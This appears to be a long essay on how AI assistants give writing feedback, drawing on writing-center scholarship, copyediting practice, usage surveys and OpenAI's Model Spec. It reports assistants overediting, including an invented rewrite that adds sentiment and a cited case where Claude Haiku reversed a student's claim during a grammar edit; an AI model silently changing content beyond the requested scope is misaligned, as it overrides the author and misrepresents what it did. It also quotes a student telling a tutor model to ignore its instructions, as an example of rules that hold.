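# How AI assistants should give writing feedback without overriding the author's voice

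## Writing feedback, the author's voice and who decides about a draft

Writing feedback is any response to a draft that aims to help its author, such as a correction, a comment, a question or a suggested sentence. Teachers, tutors, editors and friends have always given it, and people now also ask for it from conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can rewrite a page as easily as comment on it. The assistants' replies often fix real faults, but they also often change the style, tone or meaning of passages that the author was content with. Anyone who shows a draft to a chatbot therefore now faces the question of how far a helper should go in changing someone else's text, which used to concern mainly editors and tutors.

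An invented example shows the difficulty on a small scale. A woman is writing a page about her grandfather for a family reunion, and she asks an assistant to check the spelling and grammar. Her draft reads:

> My grandfather fixed radios. He never wrote nothing down so when he died the shop died with him to. I've still got his soldering iron. It doesn't work and I'm not fixing it.

The assistant returns this:

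> My grandfather was a skilled radio repairman who never documented his methods. When he passed away, his shop closed as well. I still treasure his soldering iron, which, although it no longer works, remains a lasting reminder of his legacy.

The edit corrected the misspelled "too" and removed a double negative that some readers would have held against her. But it also removed her short, flat sentences and her description of the shop as having "died". The worst loss is the ending. "I'm not fixing it" is a slightly funny refusal that leaves the relatives to work out what she feels. The assistant added a sentiment she had not expressed and called the grandfather skilled, though it knew nothing about him. Adding one letter and a comma or two would have met the request. The assistant should have asked about the double negative, since it may be how the family talks.

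Real cases are similar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, was told to edit for grammar and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, drops "perhaps", and undercuts the sentence's own conclusion that the country is not ready. The researchers generally also gave the model an expert's comments on the essay, which might explain some added material but hardly a reversal.

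### Voice, ownership and scope

The obvious complaint about the radio paragraph is that it no longer sounds like her, or has lost her voice. Scholars of writing have argued about the term "voice" for decades. Elbow (2007), in *Voice in Writing Again*, recalls that around the 1960s he and other teachers began enthusiastically promoting the idea that everyone has a real voice and can write with power. For some of them that voice was the writer's true self. Sceptics answered that people get their language from the culture around them, so there is no private self behind the prose to express. Elbow judged that by 2007 most composition scholars had discredited the idea, but readers, teachers and writers still used it. He thought there were good reasons to pay attention to voice and good reasons to ignore it, and that a teacher could usefully do both.

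In a second account, voice comes from a writer's choices rather than from a true self. Matsuda (2011) defines it as the combined effect of the features that people choose, "deliberately or otherwise", from a changing stock available in their society. On this view, the woman chose "I've still got" from the available ways of saying that she has something, whether or not she weighed the others, and she might have chosen differently for a different audience. The word "effect" suggests another account, in which voice is the reader's impression of the writer. People who read an unsigned manuscript still form a picture of who wrote it, possibly one the writer never intended.

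Here, voice means the habits of wording, rhythm, stance and self-presentation that make a text sound like its author. This is close to Matsuda's sense. It doesn't depend on whether a writer has a true self, because someone who picked up every phrase from her mother and her trade still sounds like herself. One person can also have several voices, one for the reunion and another for the landlord. A helper can check for voice in this sense, since a cousin could read both versions above and say which one was the author's. But the definition doesn't separate good habits from bad ones. Burying the main point can be as much a part of a writer's voice as a good ear, so knowing that a habit is part of the voice isn't enough to decide whether it should stay.

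The deciding factor is ownership, the writer's right to choose what the text says and how. The woman may want the double negative out. She may, on reflection, prefer the version with "legacy" in it, and if she asks for that version knowing what it changes, the assistant can provide it without overriding her. Withholding it because plain prose would be better for her would override her, a kind of interference philosophers call paternalism. Respecting a writer's ownership will therefore sometimes mean helping the writer give up a voice.

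Ownership in this sense is a standing, distinct from the feeling that a text is one's own. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Those who used the model to generate much of their text rated the result as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one, but were about as satisfied with it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others from the start, but a writer's satisfaction is still poor evidence that the voice survived.

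Finally, scope is the kinds and amount of change that a request covers. "Check the spelling and grammar" covers correcting a misspelled "too" but not adding a new feeling about a soldering iron. A helper overedits by making a kind of change the writer didn't ask for, such as altering a claim when the writer wanted commas fixed, or by changing too much, such as rewording forty sentences when the writer wanted help with the three worst. Composition teachers call it appropriation when the change replaces the writer's purposes with the helper's own, as the sentimental ending does. Many requests leave the scope open ("make this better" covers almost anything), so the helper has to find out what the writer wants or guess.

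### The tutor, the copyeditor and the teacher

A helper can also choose between directive and nondirective ways to deliver a change. Directive help tells the writer what to change or supplies the words, as in "Put another *o* on 'to'." Nondirective help asks questions and reports a reader's reactions so that the writer finds the change, as in "What do you want your cousins to think when they get to the soldering iron?" Writing tutors have disagreed for decades about which serves a writer better, and the answer depends partly on what the helper is for.

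Tutors in university writing centers, where students bring drafts for one-to-one discussion, want to produce better writers. Vance (2021), in *Writing Centers*, quotes the motto of the composition scholar Stephen North: "better writers, not better writing". A tutor who notices a run of comma errors gives a short lesson on commas and leaves the student to find and correct them, so a student can visit several times and still hand in a flawed paper. Stanford's *How to Talk to Your Students about Writing Tutoring* describes similar rules. The student sets the agenda, and the tutor explains a technique, revises one sentence with the student to show how it works, and asks the student to apply it, but does not line-edit. At Harvard, tutors did not read essays before the session. Jampel (2026), in *I Used to Think AI Could Make Me a Better Writer*, recalls being trained there not to tamper with a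 student's text, and calls the work frustrating and tedious. She writes that many papers arrived polished and left "in pieces", though with a stronger argument.

A publisher pays a copyeditor to improve the text while keeping it the author's, not to teach the author. Abdulhai and colleagues, citing a standard copyediting handbook, describe the norm as small, targeted edits that preserve the author's original voice. The copyeditor may therefore correct sentences, which the tutor refuses to do, but should rarely reopen the argument.

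Teachers also want their students to learn, but they must judge the text against a standard the student did not choose, and grade it. Stanford and Vance both say that a tutor and a student can talk more nearly as equals partly because the tutor doesn't grade the work. Students find it hard to decline a comment from the person who grades their paper, even when the teacher meant it as a suggestion.

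A tutor, a copyeditor and a teacher would each have good reason to treat the line "He never wrote nothing down" differently. The tutor asks the writer how she wants it to sound. The copyeditor leaves it alone and puts a query in the margin. The teacher marks it wrong in a formal English class but might praise it in a memoir class. Mistaking which role is needed harms the writer. Socratic questions do little for a job applicant with an hour left before the deadline, and a clean copy does little for a student who needs to learn how to build an argument. Human helpers face this problem too. Professors send students to writing centers to have the surface of a paper tidied up, as Vance notes, and a center that refuses can expect complaints and sometimes threats to its funding.

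Human helpers can usually tell from the setting which job to do, though, because students book tutors and publishers hire copyeditors. An assistant gets requests from all of these people in the same text box, often in a single line. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which used a classifier to sort conversations with Claude by their main product, gives some idea of the mixture. Written deliverables such as documents and presentations made up about a third, and explanations alone made up 17%. In conversations about coursework, documents and reports made up 21% and explanations 20%.

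People also differ in how much of the writing they hand over to an assistant. In Claude's ordinary chat or in Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Some of these people wanted to work through the piece with the assistant, while others wanted it written for them. The figures don't show which users wanted to become better writers, and an assistant often can't tell without asking.

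### How many people ask for this help

About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT has more than a billion users worldwide, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among its main uses, along with practical guidance and finding information.

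Much of that writing starts from existing text. The most detailed count is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of conversations. The sample included about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those involved modifying existing text. "Modifying" includes summarizing, so the share that bears on an author's voice is smaller than two-thirds. The count is also more than a year old, but at least one part of the pattern has held. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that writing was still more common in work messages than in others in September 2026.

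The best survey figures are for students. In Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, based on a survey of about 3,800 US college students in October 2025, 54% said they used AI daily or weekly to edit or improve their writing, but only 36% said they used it that often to write papers. The 54% is uncertain because Gallup recruited from an opt-in online panel and the percentages for single tasks probably leave out students who rarely or never use AI. The evidence for this omission is that 64% reported at least weekly help with coursework they did not understand, yet only 57% of all students used AI for any coursework that often. The share of all students who edit with AI every week is therefore likely to be somewhat below half, which is still large given that 53% said their school discouraged or prohibited AI.

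British students show the same gap between getting help from AI and having it write for them. In *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work, while 12% put AI-generated text directly into it, up from 3% in 2024.

Human writing tutoring has become harder to find at Harvard College. In July 2026 the college laid off Jane Rosenzweig, the longtime director of its undergraduate Writing Center, and over the summer it folded the center into the Academic Resource Center, a general office for study support. The Writing Center's main office space also closed, according to Jampel. Malhotra (2026), in *I’m a Writing Tutor at Harvard. The College is Failing Us*, calls the center "arguably" dismantled. The Harvard Crimson's *'As Normal As It Could Be'* (2026)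 reported in September that students could still book individual appointments, which tutors now hold in dining halls and other common spaces. Drop-in sessions were not offered at the start of term and were due to resume in October for six hours a week, down from ten.

The cuts were part of a restructuring of the whole Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and no official in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College Shutters Dudley Community, Lays Off Writing Center Director* (2026) gave AI as the reason. The evidence therefore does not show that the university was swapping tutors for chatbots. A spokesperson said that Harvard was not reducing its direct support for tutoring. The former tutors brought up AI in an open letter that drew more than 100 signatures, calling it "reckless" to weaken the center just as the technology was upending higher education. A few weeks after the layoff, by Jampel's account,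 David Deming, the dean of the College, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, recommended "acceptance, or even encouragement" of AI in writing-based courses, but his recommendation was about teaching and does not explain the cuts.

Access to tutors is the more likely link. In The Harvard Crimson's *Despite Harvard Writing Center Reshuffling, Freshmen Say They Are Finding Ways* (2026), one first-year student describes an hour with a tutor whose questions helped her reorganize a whole paper. Another had not known that the center existed, and a third said that the reduced drop-in schedule had kept her and a friend away. One tutor told the Crimson that many students used to arrive at drop-in hours panicking before a deadline and leave calm. Those students are probably the quickest to open a chatbot instead, though nobody has yet counted how many do.

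## What writing tutors learned about telling and asking

Writing tutors have argued since the 1980s about how much they should tell a student. Many learn a few fixed rules before their first session, such as never to write on the student's paper and never to talk more than the student. *Tutoring Style, Tutoring Strategy* (Corbett, 2015) reviews the debate and quotes scholars who complain that tutors hand these rules down "as gospel". The rules may be too rigid, but they respond to a real danger that the tutor will take over the text.

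Lil Brannon and C. H. Knoblauch described that danger in *On Students' Rights to Their Own Texts* (1982). Readers of an established author usually assume that the author had a reason for an odd passage, and they look for it. Brannon and Knoblauch argued that teachers tend to compare a student's draft with an ideal version in their own minds and mark the differences as faults. The student learns to guess at that version and revises toward it. The paper may well get better, but the student no longer decides what it should do. Brannon and Knoblauch wanted teachers to find out what the writer was attempting, then point out where the draft had a different effect on a reader.

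Appropriation in this sense covers only some changes to a writer's words. In the paragraph about the grandfather who fixed radios, adding the line about his legacy was appropriation, but correcting "to" was not. Tutors later blurred this difference. Carino (2003), in *Power and Authority in Peer Tutoring*, complains that writing-center scholars often treated any direct instruction as "a form of plunder rather than help".

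### The case for asking

North wrote *The Idea of a Writing Center* (1984) to correct a more basic misunderstanding. He directed the center at the State University of New York at Albany, where colleagues thought of it as a repair shop. One said he would not send a student "unless there were something like twenty-five errors per page". North replied with the motto about better writers, and his tutors worked through conversation. They asked what the piece was for, who would read it, how the writer hoped to come across and when it was due. A typical session lasted fifty minutes, and writers averaged three to four sessions each. Writers came by choice, and their tutors had not set the assignment and would not grade it. In *Talking in the Middle*, Harris (1995) likewise thought that tutors could work with students in ways that teachers could not, because tutors ranked below teachers in the academic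 hierarchy.

North was strict about the purpose of tutoring but flexible about technique. He wanted tutors "to interfere, to get in the way" of a writer's habits, and he let them compose aloud while the writer watched.

Jeff Brooks's 1991 essay "Minimalist Tutoring: Making the Student Do All the Work" was strict about technique. *Minimalist Tutoring…Online* (Sexton, 2015) lists the basic practices. The tutor sits beside the student, keeps the paper closer to the student, does not write on it, and asks the student to read it aloud. A more practised tutor also points out strengths, asks questions that lead the student to see a problem, and sets a short writing task, then walks away while the student does it. The paper stays closer to the student so that the tutor has to talk about it. Reading aloud may let the student hear a missing word without help.

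Brooks held that a tutor who repairs the paper has become an editor instead of a tutor. Corbett reports that Brooks advised tutors to copy a student's lack of interest if the student refused to take part. Thomas Thompson, another advocate of the hands-off method, told tutors not to hold a pen and not to give a student even "a particular word to complete a thought".

Looking back in the *Writing Lab Newsletter* (2015), Brooks called his essay a "wispy piece of advice" that rested on no research and on less than three years of tutoring. He still held its main point, that students who came in to have their commas fixed needed something else. But he also proposed that universities open a proofreading center next door to the writing center, with the same staff, and charge standard rates. If the same person can proofread in one room and tutor in the next, proofreading is not wrong in itself, and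 the remaining dispute is about which service the student should get.

Carino, a critic of the method, gives the best picture of it working. In an invented session, a chemistry student shows a lab report to a tutor who studies literature. The tutor asks whether she wants her main claim at the end, and she does, because lab reports build up to a conclusion. The tutor then remarks that she mixes the chemicals and heats them without explaining why, and asks for a transition. She comes up with one about waiting until the mixture had turned to a reddish syrup. The tutor could not have written that sentence, since only the student knew what had happened in the flask. Carino thinks such sessions are wonderful but rare, and that writing centers came to treat them as typical.

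### The case for telling

Earlier objections to nondirective tutoring had little effect, but tutors could not ignore *A Critique of Pure Tutoring* (Shamoon and Burns, 1995). By Carino's account, the article caused an uproar on the profession's email list. Shamoon and Burns accused writing centers of treating nondirective tutoring as a bible, and pointed to music and art, where students learn by imitating what a master shows them. They wrote that everyone in such a lesson openly admits the master knows more and can do more, and nobody thinks the student has lost anything by learning this way.

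The comparison has a weak point, because a violin student who hears the teacher play a passage still has to play it, whereas a writer who hears a good sentence can write it down and hand it in. The master class therefore supports showing writers an example and then having them try it themselves, but gives much less support to supplying finished text. Some tutors work by demonstration. Holbrook (2025), in *Getting comfortable with directive practices in the Writing Center*, describes a student at the University of Louisville who had never written a thesis statement. Holbrook wrote an abstract example, then one on the student's topic, based partly on how the student had described her position. They reworked it together, and the student then wrote one in her own words. Holbrook thinks the student would have left frustrated if the session had relied on leading questions alone.

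In "Are Writing Centers Ethical?" (1996), Irene Clark and Dave Healy argued that writing centers had adopted the rules largely out of fear, and they called the result a "pedagogy of self-defense". The centers had low status, and professors suspected tutors of writing students' papers. A tutor who never touched the pen could not easily do that.

*Intellectual Property Paranoia and the Writing Center* (Jurecka, 2004) shows how awkward a writing center's position could be. Students at Southwestern University in Texas had to pledge on each assignment that they had neither given nor received aid, yet the university ran a writing center to aid them. The center encouraged them to add "I went to the writing center" under the pledge. Other universities forbade tutors to discuss the actual assignment, or kept students away from tutors in their own field, who would have known most about writing in it.

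Clark and Healy thought this got the ethics backwards. In a passage that Jurecka quotes, they call it "worse than simplistic" to make tutors withhold useful information. A tutor who keeps quiet to avoid doing wrong has still made a choice, and the student is worse off for it. The historical part of their argument is weaker. Carino, who agrees with much of the argument, points out that writing centers also asked questions because they had seen questions work. A method adopted as a defence can still be a good one, so its origin does not settle whether tutors should keep it.

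In *Good Intentions* (1999), Nancy Grimm added that nondirective tutoring hurts some students more than others, because tutors "withhold insider knowledge" and leave students from outside the mainstream to guess what it expects. Questions can help a student work out an answer if they already partly know how an academic essay goes, but not if they have never seen one. Owain Heyden, an undergraduate tutor at Oberlin College, where more than half of the students he tutored spoke English as a second language, described what happens when a student lacks that knowledge. The student asks where a sentence should go, the tutor says "What do you think?", and the student gets angry because the tutor is supposed to be the expert.

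But one of the cases Grimm used partly supports nondirective tutoring. In Anne DiPardo's study, a tutor named Morgan kept interrupting Fannie, a Navajo student, and pushing her toward Morgan's own idea of a normal academic essay, and Fannie withdrew. DiPardo and Grimm both concluded that tutors need to practise "authentic listening". Corbett notes that letting the student talk is perhaps the most basic nondirective technique. Grimm's argument is strongest as a demand that tutors explain conventions openly, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what the student should say.

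### Carino's sliding scale

Carino tried to say when a tutor should tell and when a tutor should ask, relying mostly on a second pair of invented sessions. A first-year student has to review a campus play and spends the first page on driving there and looking for parking. In one version, the tutor knows how reviews work but only asks questions, such as why the page is there and whether the reader needs it. When the student offers to cut it, the tutor says that the choice is the student's. The student will probably cut the page, but only because the tutor seemed doubtful, and he will know no more about reviews than before.

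In the other version, the tutor explains that people read a review to decide whether to see the play, then tells the student to cut the drive and open with a sentence from his draft saying that the play will make people think. The new opening is still the student's own sentence, and he has a reason he can apply to his next review, though a strict minimalist would call this appropriation. In the first version, the tutor steered him just as firmly with questions but hid the reason. Carino even calls this an abuse of the tutor's authority.

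A tutor can therefore take over a student's text by asking questions, or give an instruction that leaves the student in control. Carino cites a case study by Jane Cogie (2001) in which a tutor told a student that she seemed to be criticizing a "stereotype". The student reorganized her paper around that word and made it much longer. Thompson's rule would forbid the tutor from supplying a key term, but the student used it for her own argument.

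Carino therefore proposed a sliding scale, in which tutors ask more when the student knows more and the tutor knows less, and tell more when the reverse is true. Carino admitted this was crude, since a shy student who knows a lot may need a push, and a confident one who knows little may need a warning.

The scale also offers no good option when neither the tutor nor the student knows the subject well enough. Carino imagines a literature tutor politely asking a weaker chemistry student whether the conclusion of a lab report could go in the first paragraph, which is bad advice for a lab report. The student is suspicious but defers to the tutor's authority, so the polite phrasing doesn't protect the student. Carino thinks the tutor should have sent the student to ask the instructor and moved on to something the tutor did understand, such as wordy sentences.

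The scale also treats knowledge as one quantity, although a draft requires several kinds. The student with the play review knew what he thought of the play but not what a review was, while the tutor knew what a review was but not what the student thought. Read this way, the scale implies that the tutor should explain the form and ask about the play in the same session.

### What happened in real sessions

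North admitted in 1984 that tutors knew little about their own sessions beyond anecdote. The largest study in Corbett's review, *Examining Our Lore* (Thompson, Whyte and colleagues, 2009), analysed 4,078 surveys about sessions at Auburn University's English Center, where 26 graduate students and 16 undergraduates tutored. First-year composition students accounted for 3,330 of the sessions. Students were satisfied when they felt that the tutor answered their questions and when they felt comfortable. It made little difference how much the tutor talked or acted like a fellow student. The tutors had learned nondirective methods in training, but they reported more satisfaction with a session the more directive they had been.

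These results count against two of the rules. If the tutor's share of the talking hardly affects satisfaction, a limit on it needs some other justification. And if students value answers, a tutor who answers every question with another question is likely to disappoint them. Harris recounted in 1992 that a student had rated her "not very effective" because "she just sat there while I had to find my own answers".

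Satisfaction is a limited measure, though. A student can leave happy with a corrected paper and make the same errors next week, and a tutor may enjoy giving answers because it feels productive. Brooks was talking about what students need, so he could accept every figure from Auburn and reply that it shows only what they want. Thompson and colleagues thought effort, challenge and independence were vital to students' engagement, so they did not recommend dropping nondirective methods. They favoured tutors who moved between protecting the writer's ownership and answering questions.

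A 2009 study by Isabelle Thompson closely analyses a single session in which a tutor did this. She coded both speech and gesture under three headings. Direct instruction covers explanations, answers and leading questions. In cognitive scaffolding, the tutor gives part of an answer or asks an open question, then withdraws as the student takes over. Motivational scaffolding includes praise, humour and sympathy. The tutor, an experienced senior, began with open questions that got the first-year student to take charge of the paper, and became more directive once the student seemed at ease. The tutor and student both rated the session highly. Thompson chose this one session because it went well, so it shows that the mixture can work but not how often. Thompson and Jo Mackiewicz later used the same three headings in *Talk about Writing*, a book about experienced tutors.

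Tutors seem to underestimate how much they tell. In an unpublished study that Carino describes, Clark found that tutors saw their sessions as less directive than the students did. Training may have led the tutors to see their sessions this way, although students may also have exaggerated the tutor's part. Students who called themselves good writers found the sessions less directive than self-described adequate or poor writers did. Carino takes this as a sign that tutors were already giving weaker writers more direction, regardless of the rules.

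Eckstein (2019), in *Directiveness in the Center*, compared what different groups of writers expected from tutoring sessions with what they reported getting. Writers with English as a first language expected a reflective session that would help them think, while second-language writers expected direction. A third group, known as Generation 1.5, expected to negotiate. The name was first used for people who immigrate as children or teenagers and so fall between the first and second generations. All three groups reported similarly directive sessions. Eckstein notes that this conflicts with studies that analyse what people say in sessions. Clark's result suggests one explanation, which is that an anxious student may hear an order in a remark that an analyst would count as a suggestion.

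The groups differ less in whether they want information. *Re-Examining the Tutor Informant Role for L1, L2, and Generation 1.5 Writers* describes a survey of 200 students across the United States who had recently seen a tutor. All three groups thought it important for tutors to supply information, and their answers were almost the same. People tend to say yes when asked whether information matters, so the survey may slightly overstate the agreement. Still, the two surveys are compatible. Writers of all backgrounds want to learn what the tutor knows, but they differ in how they expect to hear it. Expectations about language and correctness raise separate questions about whose standard applies.

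Holbrook cites a survey by Jennifer Nicklay in which writing-center consultants were most likely to feel guilty after being directive. But tutors at Auburn liked directive sessions best. Both can be true, since a tutor can think a session went well and still feel guilty about having been directive.

### What carries over to an assistant

These studies all concern people helping people, mostly in universities. A rule from them should apply to an AI assistant only if the reason behind it still holds.

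Some of the rules exist because sessions are short. A tutor with fifty minutes cannot discuss the argument and also go through the commas, so putting organization first is partly a way of rationing time. An assistant can comment on both within a minute. But short sessions also protected writers, because even a tutor who badly wanted to rewrite a ten-page paper could not have done it before the next appointment. An assistant can return all ten pages rewritten before the writer has explained what they are for. Keeping one's hands off the page therefore matters less for saving time and more for leaving the text with its author. Tutors in Sexton's online center do this by commenting in the margins and leaving the text as it is, and an assistant can do the same.

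*Building Professional Scholars* (Vorhies, 2015) describes the University of Maryland's graduate writing center, which is probably the closest human arrangement to an AI assistant. The tutor spends an hour reading up to fifteen pages and commenting directly on the draft, suggesting wording where that seems useful, and then an hour talking with the writer. Vorhies, who used to direct the center, observed that writers who knew they would leave with a marked-up draft worried less about individual sentences and were readier to discuss the whole, although minimalists would expect this approach to make writers passive. This is her impression of her own center, and the writers were graduate students with articles and dissertations to finish. The main drawback was expense, since the center saw five writers in the time that others might see ten. An AI assistant removes most of that expense, but it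 also makes it easy for a writer to take the marked-up draft and skip the conversation.

Some writers can learn without the conversation. Erica Corder, a writing coach at Virginia Tech, recalled emailing her college application essays to her older brother, who sent them back covered in red. She felt she learned more from reading his comments alone than from any high school course, and she was still using his advice two years later. Her brother did most of the editing, which Brooks would have called a poor service. Her account suggests that a writer can learn from directive help when the helper explains the changes, but it is one person's memory, and it would take experiments to show whether writers generally learn from corrections.

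An assistant usually knows far less about the writer than a tutor does. It cannot see that a student has stopped listening, as Fannie did, and it often has no earlier sessions to go on. Carino's scale is useful if it is applied separately to each kind of knowledge. An assistant often knows more than the writer about how a cover letter or a lab report normally goes, and it should tell the writer what it knows. But it does not know what happened in the flask, what the student thought of the play, or whether the family says "never wrote nothing". Only the writer can supply those things, so the assistant has to ask about them or leave them alone. When Claude Haiku reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars during a grammar edit, it substituted its own content on a point where the student was the authority.

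Carino says that "Do you want your thesis last?" is a real question when the tutor does not know, and a ploy when the tutor has already decided that the thesis should move. An assistant that has a definite view about the parking-space opening helps the writer more by stating that view and the reason for it than by asking what the opening contributes. The writer then has something definite to disagree with. Still, an unsure writer may defer to an assistant that is wrong about the form because its answers are fluent, just as the weaker chemistry student gave in to bad advice because of the tutor's position. When the convention is in doubt, the assistant should do what Carino recommends to tutors and send the writer to the instructor or the assignment sheet.

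The hardest idea to apply to AI assistants is that writers need a lesson. North and Brooks worked for universities, which exist to teach, so they could fairly presume that a student should become a better writer even when the student only wanted a better paper. Even there the presumption had limits. Eckstein, in *Goals for a Writing Center Tutorial*, describes training in which tutors learn to negotiate when a student asks for proofreading too early, perhaps by offering to look for patterns of error, rather than simply overrule the request.

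An assistant has much less reason to presume this. Someone writing to a landlord about a broken boiler has not enrolled in a course. Clark and Healy's objection to withholding help fully applies to this person, and the fear of plagiarism behind the old rules does not, though it does apply to a student who must promise that the work is his own. A pledge like Southwestern's would seem to cover help from software as well, and a student who lets an assistant supply the argument has broken it, even if the assistant asked first.

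Tutors at Louisville use a technique they call "directive non-directiveness" with writers who do not say what they want. The tutor asks whether the writer would like to read the paper aloud, hear the tutor read it, or go through it silently. If the writer says they don't mind, the tutor either picks for them or tells them they have to choose, and the session starts.

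## Working out what help the writer wants

The Louisville tutors can agree with a student on how to work before either of them looks at a sentence. An assistant usually gets the draft and the request together, and the request may be three words long. A short request is often enough, because people leave out what they expect a listener to fill in. If a writer asks "Can you check this?" about a letter that begins "Dear Hiring Committee", the assistant can already tell the genre, the reader and roughly what is at stake. It should look for such clues before asking the writer anything.

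An assistant should look first at the verb in the writer's request, because it limits the kinds of change the writer has agreed to. A writer who says "proofread" wants corrections, and one who says "tighten" wants fewer words. "Improve" doesn't specify what is wrong, and "Thoughts?" is a request for an opinion, with no edited text. The genre and the reader then determine what counts as a fault. A sentence fragment is fine in a toast but could count against an applicant in a grant proposal.

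The stage of the draft and the deadline affect which help the writer can use. A note such as "[find date]", or a paragraph that breaks off halfway, means the writer is still drafting, so there is little point in fixing commas in a paragraph the writer may cut. If the draft is finished and due tonight, the commas are worth fixing, but the writer can't use even good advice to start again from a different angle.

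It is harder to tell whether the writer wants to learn or just to finish. A course number at the top of the page is a clue, and so is a remark like "I keep losing marks for this." Sometimes the product is set up for one or the other. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an algebra tutor that the developer has told to give only hints. When a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. A school could set up a writing assistant in the same way. In an ordinary chatbot, no school has set such a rule, so the writer decides which kind of help to get.

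### How copyeditors size a job

Copyeditors get vague requests too, and they deal with them by agreeing on the size of the job before they start. They commonly speak of light, medium and heavy copyediting, though the boundaries vary between publishers. In a light edit, the copyeditor corrects outright errors, makes dates and capitals consistent, and leaves clumsy but correct sentences alone. A medium edit also smooths awkward or wordy sentences, and the copyeditor suggests fixes for bigger tangles. In a heavy edit, the copyeditor rewrites confusing passages and may reorder them. An invented notice for a block of flats shows the difference:

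> Due to the fact that the boiler have been out since Tuesday, residents will be without hot water until such time as the part arrives, its coming from Leeds.

A light edit changes "have" to "has", adds the apostrophe to "its" and replaces the last comma with a semicolon. A medium edit might produce "The boiler has been out since Tuesday, so residents will be without hot water until the part arrives from Leeds." A heavy edit puts the news first: "There will be no hot water until a part for the boiler arrives from Leeds. The boiler has been out since Tuesday." The copyeditor would not be allowed to add an apology from the management at any level.

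The notice also lacks a date for the part, and no copyeditor can supply one. Editors handle gaps like this with an author query, a short note asking the author to settle a point the editor can't. A good query covers one point and is quick to answer, such as "Do you know when the part is due? Residents will want a date." Editors also query things that look wrong but may be right, such as a double negative, because a silent correction would take the decision away from the author. But every query takes the author some time, so copyeditors don't send one about a plain misspelling.

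Freelance editors often edit a page or two as a sample, so the client can see what a level of editing means in practice. An assistant can do this in seconds by editing the first paragraph and asking whether to continue the same way. Most writers would find that question easier to answer than one about levels, since few know the terms.

Everyday requests match the levels only roughly. In publishing, for example, a proofreader checks the final pages for errors that remain after copyediting. Most people who ask a chatbot to "proofread" have had no copyeditor, so a light copyedit is the closest match.

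| Request | Closest level | Cautious reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Proofread this", "check my grammar" | Light | Correct clear errors and query anything that may be deliberate |
| "Polish this", "make it flow" | Light to medium | Rework only the sentences that are hard to follow |
| "Tighten this" | Medium | Cut words, but keep every claim and the order |
| "Make it more professional" | Medium | Replace wording that is too casual for this reader and keep the content |
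| "Improve this", "make this better" | Unclear | Do a medium edit at most, and query content and structure |
| "Rewrite this" | Heavy | Write new sentences with the same facts, opinions and degree of certainty |
| "Thoughts?", or a draft with no request | None | Comment, and leave the text as it is |

"Improve", "polish" and "more professional" are the most ambiguous requests. The cautious reading is usually the smaller change, because it is easier for a writer to ask for more edits than to compare two versions sentence by sentence to find what was lost. But a job applicant whose letter comes back with only three commas corrected may send off a weak letter without learning that more help was available. The assistant can avoid most of this problem by adding a sentence about what it left alone, for example that the second paragraph repeats the first and could be cut.

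A user who pastes a draft without a request is like the user in OpenAI's Model Spec who pastes an error message and hopes for an explanation. OpenAI wants the model to work out what the user wants and, if that is unclear, to give a robust answer or a safe guess and state its assumptions. For a draft, comments are the safe guess because they leave the writer's text unchanged.

### When to ask and when to guess

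When a request is still unclear after a careful reading, the Model Spec says the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and check the conversation or any available files before asking. Unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous, the model should normally attempt the task and say what further information would help. If a question would be trivial, the model should state an assumption that the user can correct.

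Two of the Spec's examples show when a model should guess what the user wants and when it should ask. In the first, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester without naming a state. The model should assume Rochester, New York, and say that it can cover another Rochester if the user meant one, because the user will spot a wrong guess at once and lose only a few seconds. In the second, a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for her husband. The model should ask what tone she wants and whether there are any memories she'd like to mention, because without those details it can only write a generic card.

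A wrong guess about an edit, like the one about Rochester, does little harm as long as the writer notices it, since they still have the original. The woman with the soldering iron would see straight away that someone had added a line about her grandfather's legacy, but a student might well miss a reversed comparison in an otherwise careful grammar edit. A wrong guess also does more harm when the assistant works directly in the writer's document, or when the writer is about to press send.

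The Spec also distinguishes steps that a request makes necessary from steps that go beyond what the request clearly implies. The model should say when it is taking a necessary step but need not wait for approval, and it should get confirmation before doing anything further. OpenAI mainly had actions such as payments and emails in mind, but the rule also suits editing. Cutting a 900-word essay to 600 words requires dropping some material, so the assistant makes the cuts and lists what it dropped. The request doesn't imply a new thesis, even if the new thesis would be shorter, so the assistant has to ask before changing it.

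In its rules for models that carry out longer tasks, OpenAI warns that constantly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. A writer who gets forty separate queries about contractions will probably approve every change without reading it. She may think about the choice if the assistant instead asks once about contractions in general and gives two examples.

*Overcoming RLHF* (2024) found that more than 23% of 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were severely under-specified, meaning they left out something important. The queries covered many subjects, so the figure for drafts could be higher or lower. The paper's comparison of possible responses is more useful here. It rates them by how much effort they require from the user and how useful the final answer is. For example, when a user asks whether an outfit is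 appropriate for an event, a chatbot can refuse, simply say yes, hedge by listing every factor that might matter, interrogate the user about height and favourite colour, or ask only what the user is wearing and what the dress code is.

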